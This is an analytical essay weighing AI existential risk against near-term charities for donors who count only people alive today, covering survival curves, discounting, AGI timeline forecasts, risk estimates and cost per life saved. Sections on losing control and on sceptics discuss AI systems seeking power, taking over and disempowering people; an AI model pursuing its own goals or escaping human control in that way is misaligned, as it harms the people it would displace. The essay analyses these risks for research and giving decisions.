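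Thornley's ratio measures how much of a benefit remains when people not yet born aren't counted. It doesn't show how much weaker the case gets as arrival moves later, because it starts from the total loss in 2035. Showing that would also require knowing how the total changes with the arrival date.

Shulman and Thornley apply the 80% to the $646 billion, but the 80% comes from counting years of life, while the $646 billion values each American life at $7 million, whatever the person's age. In a footnote, they also value the benefit by life-years throughout. Averting the catastrophe would save about 14.6 billion American life-years, and at $100,000 for each year of healthy life the measures are worth about $412 billion, just above the $400 billion limit they put on the cost. Taking 80% of the $412 billion leaves about $330 billion, which is below that limit.

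This doesn't defeat their argument. They regard $100,000 as a low price for a year of life, and they think the measures would probably cut the risk by five times as much as they assume here. With that larger reduction, the benefit to living Americans is about $1.6 trillion, even at the low price. But the cautious assumptions alone don't support the claim about living people, which needs either the larger reduction or a higher price.

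Shulman and Thornley also say that 6.45% of US citizens alive today will die of other causes within ten years. They compare the number of Americans in 2025 with the projected number aged ten or over in 2035. The world's figure is 8%, which is odd because the United States has a much older population. The reason is probably immigration. People who move to the country after 2025 offset some of the deaths in the 2035 count, so the share of deaths must be higher than 6.45%. A survival curve for the whole world avoids this problem.

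### Discounting

Governments usually reduce the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage, called the discount rate, for each year it is delayed. According to Shulman and Thornley, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses rates of 2% and 3%, and the federal office that oversees regulation tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. At 7%, a benefit ten years away loses about half its value, so $1.27 trillion worth of American lives counts as $646 billion.

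Discounting comes on top of the two curves. After 30 years, 73% of today's people are still alive. A 2% discount rate cuts their weight to 40% of today's total, a 3% rate to 30% and a 7% rate to less than 10%. For life-years, each year of life loses value according to when the person would have lived it. The case then falls to half its present strength at these dates:

| Annual discount rate | Counting lives | Counting life-years |
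|---|---|---|
| None | 49 years from now | 27 years from now |
| 2% | 24 years | 18 years |
| 3% | 18 years | 15 years |
| 7% | 9 years | 9 years |

At the higher discount rates, choosing between lives and life-years makes little difference, because discounting causes almost all of the decline in the loss over time. Even a 2% rate brings the halving date for lives forward by 25 years, slightly more than switching from lives to life-years does without discounting.

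Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for discounting future deaths: opportunity costs and people's preference for having good things sooner. Opportunity costs matter because a dollar invested for 30 years can buy more than a dollar spent now, so a donor who could invest the money should compare giving now with giving later. But that doesn't make a death in 2056 any less bad for the person who dies.

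The second reason is harder to accept for a near-termist who wants to give equal weight to everyone alive today. A 7% rate gives a death in 2056 about an eighth of the weight of a death now. A girl who is ten today will be 40 then, and her death would presumably matter as much to her and her family as the death of a 40-year-old does today. Such a near-termist has good reason to leave this kind of discounting out, or at least to keep the rate low. A government agency has less choice, since its rules may set the rate.

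### Young and old countries

The world curves average over populations of very different ages. According to Visic, the median age is 50.2 in Japan and 15.9 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. About 30% of Japanese people are 65 or over and would have to live to at least 95 to see 2056. In the Congo, 3% are that old, and almost half the population is under 15.

*All countries*, a table of 2026 estimates from France's institute for demographic studies (INED), lists 7.5 deaths a year per 1,000 people in Africa and 11.4 in Europe. Yet life expectancy at birth is 64 in Africa and nearly 80 in Europe. Europe's death rate is higher only because its people are older, which also makes its survival curve fall faster at first.

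Subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth gives a rough estimate of how long a typical person has left. The result is about 45 years in Africa, where the median age is 19.5, and about 36 in Europe, where it is 43.1. Both estimates are too low, because anyone who has reached the median age has already survived the risks of earlier years. The African estimate is probably further off, since about 42 in 1,000 babies there die before their first birthday, which lowers life expectancy at birth. The real gap between the two continents is therefore likely to be wider than nine years.

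A later arrival date weakens the case faster for a country with an older population. If Europeans have about 40 years left on average, each year of delay removes about 2.5% of the life-years they have at stake, compared with 2% for the world. If governments counted only their own living citizens, a European government would have less reason than an African one to prepare for AI arriving in 2060, relative to what each has at stake now. The United States, where 19% of people are aged 65 or over, is somewhere in between.

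The rest of the world is getting older too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) projects that the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 10.5% in 2025 to 19.6% in 2060. The Pew Research Center reports that the median age is projected to be 42 in 2100, close to Europe's today. If AI still hasn't arrived by then, presentists will count a new set of living people, who will have fewer years left on average than people alive today unless lifespans have become much longer.

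## Estimating when AI arrives and how likely it is to kill people

People alive today have about 400 billion years of life ahead of them, and less than half of that will remain in thirty years. The case for AI risk based on these people therefore depends on how likely AI is to arrive in the next few decades, and how likely it is to kill people if it does arrive. Forecasters disagree about both, but much more about the second.

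### When forecasters expect it

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and hardly any are about transformative AI as such. AGI is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that is better than the best people at nearly everything. Definitions of AGI vary so much that two people who expect the same future can give dates many years apart.

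About 1,900 people on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, have estimated when someone will announce the first "general AI system". In the second half of 2026 their median was November 2030, with a 25% chance of a date before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036. The criteria for the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, are fairly easy to meet. One is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to catch the AI out, and a system could pass that without having much effect on the economy. The site's users expect about 28 months between a weaker kind of AGI and the first superintelligence, though they give a 25% chance to a gap of nearly ten years or more.

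The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, expects much more, much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Three months earlier, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had put less than a 4% chance on AI speeding up progress that much by November.

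These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group's previous post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), explains that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A donor needs a probability that also accounts for a possible slowdown. If a donor accepts a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies impose a long delay, the overall chance of arrival before 2028 drops to 35%.

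The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. AI had just solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics, including one of the Millennium Prize problems, by trying ideas persistently and connecting results from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks AI research rewards these abilities even more than mathematics does, because AI companies want methods that work and don't much care about theory. One reader replied that he uses AI at work every day and sees no sign of this. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he agrees that today's models can't simply take over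 white-collar jobs, since they learn poorly. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, and on automated research then fixing the models' remaining weaknesses.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that last step. If AI improves its own software but the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, progress might keep accelerating or it might slow down, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence that it will keep accelerating. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

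Larger panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

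The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century, which they gave an 80% chance. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057 rather than 2050. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a conditional median of 2047.

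Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The respondents gave a 10% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. But when they were asked about fully automating every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap of almost seventy years suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled view.

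| Forecaster | When they made it | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | second half of 2026 | general AI | median 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median 2040 |
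| Grace's AI researchers | late 2023 | machines better and cheaper at every task | median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | spring 2026 | AGI, in the view of most of the panel | median about 2057 |

### How far the dates have moved

Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. In 2021 he put the chance at a little over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 in 2022. Metaculus users had a median of 2041 at that time. By October 2025 their median was June 2033 on the question that Anthony (2020) had posted, and a year later it was about November 2030, eleven years earlier than in 2022.

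80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and finds that every group shortened its timelines, though it considers none of them especially reliable. Repeated revisions in the same direction don't necessarily justify revising further, since a run of surprises can end. Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides better evidence by scoring forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

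This is a good reason to give less weight to the panel's median of about 2057, especially as the panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. It is a weaker reason to believe in 2027, because someone can be right about test scores 18 months ahead and still be wrong about how quickly AI takes over the work of a whole economy. Nobody has a track record on that second kind of forecast. A median anywhere from 2029 to the early 2040s seems easy to defend in late 2026. A median of 2070 is now hard to defend, though plenty of thoughtful people held it five years ago and some still do.

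### Losing control and dying

Researchers' estimates of the danger have changed much less than their estimates of when AI will arrive. In a 2016 survey, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was between 14% and 19%.

The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Readers who have no idea which researchers to trust, and so give each the same chance of being right, should average their probabilities, which gives the mean. Those who think the highest answers come from people who haven't thought carefully about the question will prefer something closer to the median. Using the mean instead of the median changes the expected deaths by a factor of two or three, as much as the difference between a short timeline and a long one.

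A bigger problem with using these figures is that Grace's survey combined two outcomes by asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If AI systems permanently took control of everything but everybody lived to 90, humanity would have lost its future without anyone dying early. Longtermists may regard this as nearly as bad as extinction, but it adds nothing to the near-termist's count of deaths. A near-termist could still reasonably count it as another kind of harm.

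Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, distinguishes the chance of an AI takeover from the chance that many people die as a result. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports on lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and nobody can stop them any more than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks the odds of a takeover within three years are roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He was less definite about deaths, saying only that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during the takeover or soon after it.

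Kokotajlo made the same distinction when Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill us all within a few years. He replied that humans will probably have lost control by then unless there is a substantial slowdown, but that he doesn't think we will probably all be dead.

To get from takeover to deaths, one needs the chance that a takeover kills most people, plus the chance that AI kills most people in some other way:

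**risk of death = chance of takeover × chance that a takeover kills most people + chance of mass death without a takeover**

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. He added a 9% chance that most people die from other causes within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, bringing the total chance that most people die to 20%. One forum writer estimates a 10% chance of dying in an AI-caused catastrophe within two years, and expects much of the early danger to come from engineered diseases, which could kill people without an AI takeover.

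Christiano's more recent figures imply something similar. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano puts the risk of a takeover within the next year closer to 10% than 1%. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will arrive within the same year if nobody slows down. Assuming a takeover requires such a system, the risk of takeover if one is built is about 30%. If half of takeovers are still deadly, the risk of death from takeover alone is about 15%.

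He also told his Toronto audience that AI was the most likely cause of death for most of them. No other single cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths, so taken literally, his claim implies a risk of death from AI of perhaps a quarter.

Other forecasters give far lower numbers when the question is only about extinction. Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1%, but only 168 people have answered, and none of them could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Dividing by each group's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 raises these to only about 0.5% and 3.5%. These estimates exclude catastrophes that fall short of extinction, such as an event that kills 7 billion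 people and leaves a billion alive.

Estimates of the conditional risk of death run from about 0.5% to 20% or more, a forty-fold range. Plausible disagreements about when AI arrives change the near-termist case far less.

### Why some people put the risk low

Many sceptics point out that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, set out the steps in 2021. Supposing that it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act on their own at a high level, he gave:

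- an 80% chance that people have strong incentives to build them
- a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use
- a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do enormous damage
- a 40% chance that this goes as far as disempowering nearly everyone
- a 95% chance that the result is an existential catastrophe

These probabilities multiply to 7.9%. Slightly lower probabilities at each step give a much smaller result. For example, 70%, 30%, 50%, 30% and 90% multiply to less than 3%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10% by 2070, even without assuming that such systems become feasible.

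Sceptics have several reasons for optimism at these steps. The people running AI companies don't want to die, and once they notice a serious threat they will put their best engineers on it. Intelligence doesn't have to come with a drive to take over. A dog, for example, can handle the physical world better than most robots have, yet it does more or less what its owner wants. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may pick up some concern for people, perhaps enough to keep us alive even if they end up in control. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much can be concluded from the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice.

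Sceptics also point out, fairly, that most people who spend months estimating the risk from AI were already worried about it, so the published estimates are probably biased upwards.

The argument about companies is the weakest of these, because noticing a threat isn't enough if nobody knows how to fix it. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and Lifland and colleagues don't think the companies are on track to make even a superhuman AI researcher safe. The argument that AI may care about us a little is stronger, particularly for a near-termist, since a little concern could be enough to prevent the deaths even if people still lost control. That is a reason to set the risk of death well below the risk of takeover, but it doesn't seem strong enough to get the risk of death down to 1%, given how little anyone knows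 about what a much more capable system would want.

### Three forecasters

People usually quote only the median of a timeline, but two timelines with the same median can put very different amounts at stake.

Suppose a survey asks Ana and Ben for their median estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, and both say 2070. Ana thinks that current methods may well lead to it soon, and that if they don't, nobody will build it for a long time. She gives a 45% chance to arrival by the end of 2036, 5% to the late 2060s up to 2070, and 50% to after 2100 or never. Ben gives 50% to the 2060s, counting 2070, and 50% to after 2100 or never. If arrival always led to catastrophe, people alive today would lose about 165 billion life-years in expectation on Ana's timeline and 65 billion on Ben's. The case for worrying is therefore about two and a half times as strong on Ana's timeline as on Ben's, even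 though their medians are the same.

Three hypothetical forecasters cover most of the range of opinion on when AI will arrive. The forecaster with short timelines has a median of about 2030, and her forecast is close to the one on Metaculus. The forecaster with middle timelines has a median of about 2040, like Erdil, and also gives a substantial chance that AI will arrive in the next few years. The forecaster with long timelines has a median of about 2070 but still gives a 10% chance that AI will arrive by the end of 2036, as Karnofsky did in 2016 and 2021.

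| Arrival | Life-years left, as a share of today's | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 95% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 2031–2036 | 85% | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| 2037–2046 | 70% | 12% | 25% | 12% |
| 2047–2066 | 46% | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| 2067–2100 | 15% | 3% | 8% | 28% |
| After 2100 or never | about 0% | 3% | 7% | 25% |

Multiplying each period's probability by the share of life-years left in that period, then adding the results, gives the share at stake under each forecast. For the long forecaster, this is 0.03 × 95% + 0.07 × 85% + 0.12 × 70% + 0.25 × 46% + 0.28 × 15%, or about 33% of the 400 billion life-years that people alive today have left.

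| | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years at stake | 320 billion | 260 billion | 130 billion |
| Lives at stake | 7.4 billion | 6.5 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Share of the life-years that comes from arrival by 2036 | 85% | 56% | 27% |

These totals are for the case where AI's arrival always brings catastrophe, so the expected loss is each total multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if AI arrives. With a 5% risk of death, the forecaster with short timelines expects people alive today to lose 16 billion life-years to AI, and the forecaster with long timelines expects them to lose 6.5 billion.

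Moving the median forty years later cuts the life-years at stake by only about 60%. Much of what remains for the long forecaster comes from early dates that she considers unlikely. The 10% chance of arrival by 2036 accounts for 27% of her total, and the 22% chance by 2046 accounts for just over half. Arrival after 2066, which she thinks is more than 50% likely, accounts for about an eighth. If she ruled out arrival before 2047 and moved that 22% to the years 2047–2066, her median would stay at about 2070, but her case based on people alive today would shrink by about a fifth.

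Someone who says "AI is probably fifty years away" hasn't given a near-termist reason to ignore it. They also need to say how sure they are that it won't arrive within ten years. After the forecasting errors of the past few years, putting the chance of AI by 2036 much below 10% would take a lot of confidence.

### Why a later arrival may be less dangerous

All of this assumes that the conditional risk is the same whenever AI arrives. Most people who have thought about it expect the risk to be lower if AI arrives later, because researchers will have longer to work out how to make it safe and societies longer to build defences.

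Eli Lifland, posting as elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked forum readers how the risk varies with the arrival date, since he knew of no survey that had asked. His own answer was:

| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival in this period | Risk of existential catastrophe if it arrives then |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
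| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying across and adding up gives an overall risk of about 50%. The risk declines only gently with later arrival because Lifland thought extra time helps in only some possible futures. He gave a 10% chance that ordinary precautions are enough, in which case time makes little difference. He gave 20% to success mainly through hard technical work, where time helps most, and another 20% to success through both technical work and coordination to slow AI down. In that last case, he was unsure whether delay helps at all, because the companies or governments leading the race in 2050 might care less about safety than those leading it when he wrote.

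McAleese assumed a much steeper decline. He put the risk from superintelligence built in 2022 at about 50%, between the 90% he thought possible with no safety research and Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI this century. He guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. He expected the easy discoveries to come first, which would slow progress, but he also expected the number of researchers to grow and their experiments to become more relevant as the systems they studied got closer to the dangerous ones. He thought these effects would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall in a straight line and reach zero in about 2072. He described the estimates as very uncertain, and a risk of exactly zero isn't believable at any date.

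Both sets of figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes disempowerment, so they overstate the risk of death. They are still useful for showing how the risk changes with the arrival date. If the conditional risk is constant, the short-timeline forecaster has 2.5 times as much at stake as the long-timeline forecaster. The ratio rises to about 2.8 with Lifland's figures and to 4 with McAleese's straight line. The share of the long-timeline forecaster's total that comes from arrival by 2036 also rises, from 27% with constant risk to about 30% with Lifland's figures and about 44% with McAleese's.

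Two forum writers compared their own chances of dying in a global catastrophe by 2040 and disagreed widely about when most of the risk would come. One put 40% of that risk before mid-2028 and 80% before 2030, reasoning that much of the danger lies in worlds where nobody has time to build defences. The other put 1% before mid-2028 and 5% before 2030. They disagreed partly about when AI will arrive, but the first writer's point about the lack of time to prepare would apply to any early arrival.

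The risk could also rise with time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* says that if AI research is fully automated only by 2035, the United States would probably still be ahead, but China might well have become the front-runner, and other companies or a government project could have overtaken today's leading labs. Someone who trusts the current leaders more than their likely successors might expect a later arrival to be worse. McAleese mentions war and a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates during a delay and AI then improves suddenly. He also points out that a delay leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a safe superintelligence could remove.

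More time before AI arrives probably lowers the risk, because safety research has barely begun to deal with systems as capable as the ones that worry people. Lifland's estimate, which falls gradually from 60% to 45% over several decades, looks more reasonable than McAleese's line because it allows for a lot of research and for the chance that the research doesn't solve the problem.

### The chance of dying young from AI

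In 2022, a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain used these forecasts to calculate a personal statistic. He was annoyed that people called AI safety a longtermist cause, and he wanted to show that AI threatened him and the people he knew.

He multiplied the probability of AI arriving in each year, taken from Cotra's forecast, by Carlsmith's 7.9%. This came to a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI over the next 30 years. He used British mortality tables to put his chance of dying from anything else in that period at 5.3%. So if he died within 30 years, the chance that AI would be the reason was 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. No other single cause was nearly as likely, and he concluded that AI was his most likely reason to die young.

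A reader found a mistake in the spreadsheet. The calculation for ordinary causes allowed for the chance that the man had died in an earlier year, but the calculation for AI didn't, so it could count him as dying in a road accident in 2035 and again because of AI in 2045. The correction is small for someone of 23. At most 5.3% of the AI deaths can be double-counted, so the 3.7% can't fall below 3.5%, and the 41% can't fall below about 40%. The mistake would be serious for someone in their early sixties, who has only about a one-in-five chance of living another 30 years. The survival curve makes this correction for the whole population.

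The reader's second objection is harder to answer. Even on these assumptions, a man of 23 is unlikely to die within 30 years, and if he does, it will be from something that kills young people. The same method would make bus accidents look more important than Alzheimer's disease, because Alzheimer's rarely kills anyone before their fifties. The statistic would be a good guide to decisions only for someone who didn't care about his life after 2052.

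The author accepted much of this. He had already noted that over a long enough period the chance of dying from natural causes approaches 100%, while the chance of dying from AI can't exceed 7.9%. But he replied that dying young is much worse than dying old. If he avoids Alzheimer's, something else will kill him soon after, but if he avoids being hit by a bus, he probably has another 60 years.

Both points are right, and counting the expected years of life lost addresses both. If he would otherwise live to about 80, and the average age at which AI would kill him is about 41, a 3.7% chance of being killed by AI reduces his life expectancy by about a year and a half. That figure is less striking than 41%, but it takes into account the years after 2052. It is still a large loss from a single cause of death that most people his age never think about.

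The bigger weakness is the 7.9%, because Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity is permanently disempowered, and the calculation assumes this would always kill the man. If it would kill him in only half of cases, the 3.7% falls to less than 2%. Shorter timelines raise the estimate. For a man who is 23 today, keeping the 7.9%, the chance of an AI catastrophe within 30 years is about 7% on the shortest of the three forecasters' timelines, 6% on the middle one and 3% on the longest. If half of these catastrophes would kill him, his risk of dying from AI is below the 5.3% risk from everything else on all three timelines.

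He thought the original numbers were too low and would have used a 25% risk and a median of 2040. Even so, he didn't think the result gave him a selfish reason to work on AI safety, because one person can hardly change the risk. He also didn't think it proved that people who consider only those alive today should put AI before other causes, because that also depends on how much the work achieves for its cost.

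## Comparing what money does for AI risk and for other causes

A donor can use the forecasts to work out how many life-years AI puts at risk, but not how many a donation would save. To compare AI risk with another cause, the donor also needs to know how much a donation would reduce the risk and how much good the same money would do for the other cause.

### How people guess at tractability

The quickest way to estimate what money does for AI risk is to ask someone who knows the field. 80,000 Hours once estimated that another $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, thought the figure was substantially lower, given the projects available to fund. A forum commenter who wants to slow AI down thinks $1 million of work toward that goal could easily cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Another forum writer proposed a fund that would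 pay $100 million to $1 billion for a cut of the same size.

These prices differ by a factor of up to a thousand. As one reader pointed out, the last one is a proposal about how much donors should be willing to pay rather than an estimate, and it doesn't show that anyone can deliver the reduction at that price.

Another method compares total spending with total risk. In one forum exchange, a writer assumed an 80% chance of AGI in our lifetimes, a 5% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe and a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction. The writer then guessed that all of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had solved 1% of the problem. On these assumptions, the spending saved about 320,000 lives in expectation. At the roughly $500 million estimated in the discussion, each life cost about $1,600. If the money solved only 0.1% of the problem, each life cost about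 $16,000. The method also averages over all past spending, but a new donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar.

The most detailed model starts from the number of researchers. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, give a cost of $16 to $12,000 per present life saved through AI safety, though they cite the figure as an unpublished result. The following year Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, set out the inputs:

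- about 500 people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems exist
- doubling all the work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes, with a range from 0.1% to 10%
- recruiting one researcher now eventually adds 2.3 to the field
- a researcher costs $6 million over a career

If another 500 researchers avert 3% of the bad outcomes, the average one averts 0.006%. Because returns diminish, the first averts about 1.4 times the average, and the extra recruits bring the total to about 0.019%. In the model, the risk from AI averages about 5.5% and a catastrophe kills 9 billion people. So $6 million saves about 96,000 lives in expectation, or $63 per life. The range of $16 to $12,000 comes from varying all the inputs at once.

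The 9 billion is too high for a near-termist, because the model spreads the risk over a century without allowing for how many people alive today will still be alive when a catastrophe happens. If AI arrives by 2100, the survival curve gives about 7 billion on the middle of the three timelines in the last section and 5.5 billion on the long one. These figures raise the cost per life by about 30% and 65%. The guess about doubling the work matters much more, because the top of its range is a hundred times the bottom.

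No experiment could settle that guess, because it would have to compare survival across many worlds with different safety budgets. Researchers can test whether a technique reduces how often a model gives deceptive answers, but nobody knows how to convert the result into a change in the chance of catastrophe. Hindsight wouldn't help much either. If AI arrives in 2035 and nobody dies, safety research may have prevented a catastrophe, or there may never have been one to prevent. The economic model in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* has the same problem, since the spending it can justify depends on how effective that spending is.

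GiveWell's estimates have errors too. In *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell staff discuss a programme that did twice as much good per dollar as they had expected, and one calls the estimates behind their grants "pretty noisy". But a twofold error is tiny compared with a range whose top is 750 times its bottom.

The methods above also assume that safety work helps. One critic thinks much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. The default settings of one cost-effectiveness model give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 30% chance of doing harm if it has any. If the harms are as large as the benefits, they cancel more than 40% of the expected good. The case still holds after that reduction, but a donor who thinks harm is nearly as likely as benefit should expect almost no net benefit from the average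 project.

### The first $3 billion and the next $30 billion

Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending removes the same share of the risk. If everyone else spends *S* before AI arrives, a donor adds *d*, and each doubling removes a share *r*, then:

**share of the risk removed = r × log₂((S + d) ÷ S)**

With their average of a 3% reduction in risk per doubling of spending, adding $1 billion to $3 billion removes about 1.2% of the risk. Adding $1 billion to $30 billion removes only 0.14%.

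The range of $16 to $12,000 is for money added after roughly the first $3 billion, so on this model the earlier money is even more cost-effective. Denkenberger and colleagues compare this range with $900 to $7,000 for GiveWell's charities and conclude that AI safety is generally the cheaper way to save people alive today. The ranges overlap, but the geometric midpoint for AI safety is about $440, well below the charities' range.

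Todd objected, in a comment on Lifland's post, that a new donation would not be part of the first billion dollars spent on existential risk. The world will probably spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and perhaps hundreds. Todd thought returns on money added to that total were probably 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion, so someone who counts only people alive today could easily prefer malaria nets. One of the model's authors agreed that logarithmic returns were reasonable and said that the favourable result applied only to about the first $3 billion. With $30 billion already spent, the midpoint rises from $440 to $4,400 per life, which is about the cost per life for GiveWell's charities.

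Lifland was less sure that returns fall so fast. Researchers hadn't agreed on how to approach the problem, so there may have been no easy discoveries to fund early on. Todd conceded that returns might rise over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. But it is hard to see why they would keep rising after tens of billions.

Spending on AI safety has grown a lot since 2017, when it was about $9 million for the whole field, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main funders expect to give in 2026. Its figures for Longview, a group that advises donors, imply about $350 million, up from a little over $60 million in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Together these come to roughly $500 million, not counting Coefficient Giving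 (formerly Open Philanthropy), companies or governments.

Far more money may follow. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. But most of any new wealth won't go to AI safety. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts with an estimate that donors could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes, then asks how much would be left after delays in selling shares, slow payouts and gifts to other causes. If a tenth of the lower figure reached AI safety, the field would get $3.7 billion a year, more than the first $3 billion in a single year. One forum writer doubts that research could absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and would spend the money on political influence instead.

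Todd's objection is therefore stronger than when he made it in 2022, but its strength depends on the timeline. Suppose the field has already spent $2 billion and will spend $1 billion a year. If AI arrives in 2030, the total by then is $6 billion. If it arrives in 2060, the total is $36 billion, and a dollar given today removes a sixth as much of the risk as it would with a 2030 arrival. A later arrival weakens the near-termist case both because fewer of the people alive today are left to save and because other donors have more time to give.

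### What GiveWell's charities achieve

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives the average cost of saving a life with its grants from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination in northern Nigeria | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

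The $4,500 figure used so far is still near the middle of this range, although nets now cost a little more. From 2009 to 2024, GiveWell directed more than $1.45 billion to these charities and expects the money to save about 340,000 lives, or one for every $4,300.

The number of years to credit for each life is less certain. Forum writers who work with GiveWell's figures estimate that it credits 37 to 40 healthy years for saving a child's life, though a young child in Africa who survives can expect to live sixty years or more. At $4,500 a life, 37 years works out to about $120 per healthy year, compared with $64 per year for the 70 years assumed earlier. The life-years at stake from AI aren't adjusted for health, so comparing their cost with the $120 figure makes AI work look almost twice as cost-effective as it should.

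### Rivals that may beat malaria nets

Malaria nets are the usual comparison because the evidence for them is so good, but other causes may save more lives per dollar. To be the best use of money, AI work has to save more lives per dollar than those causes too.

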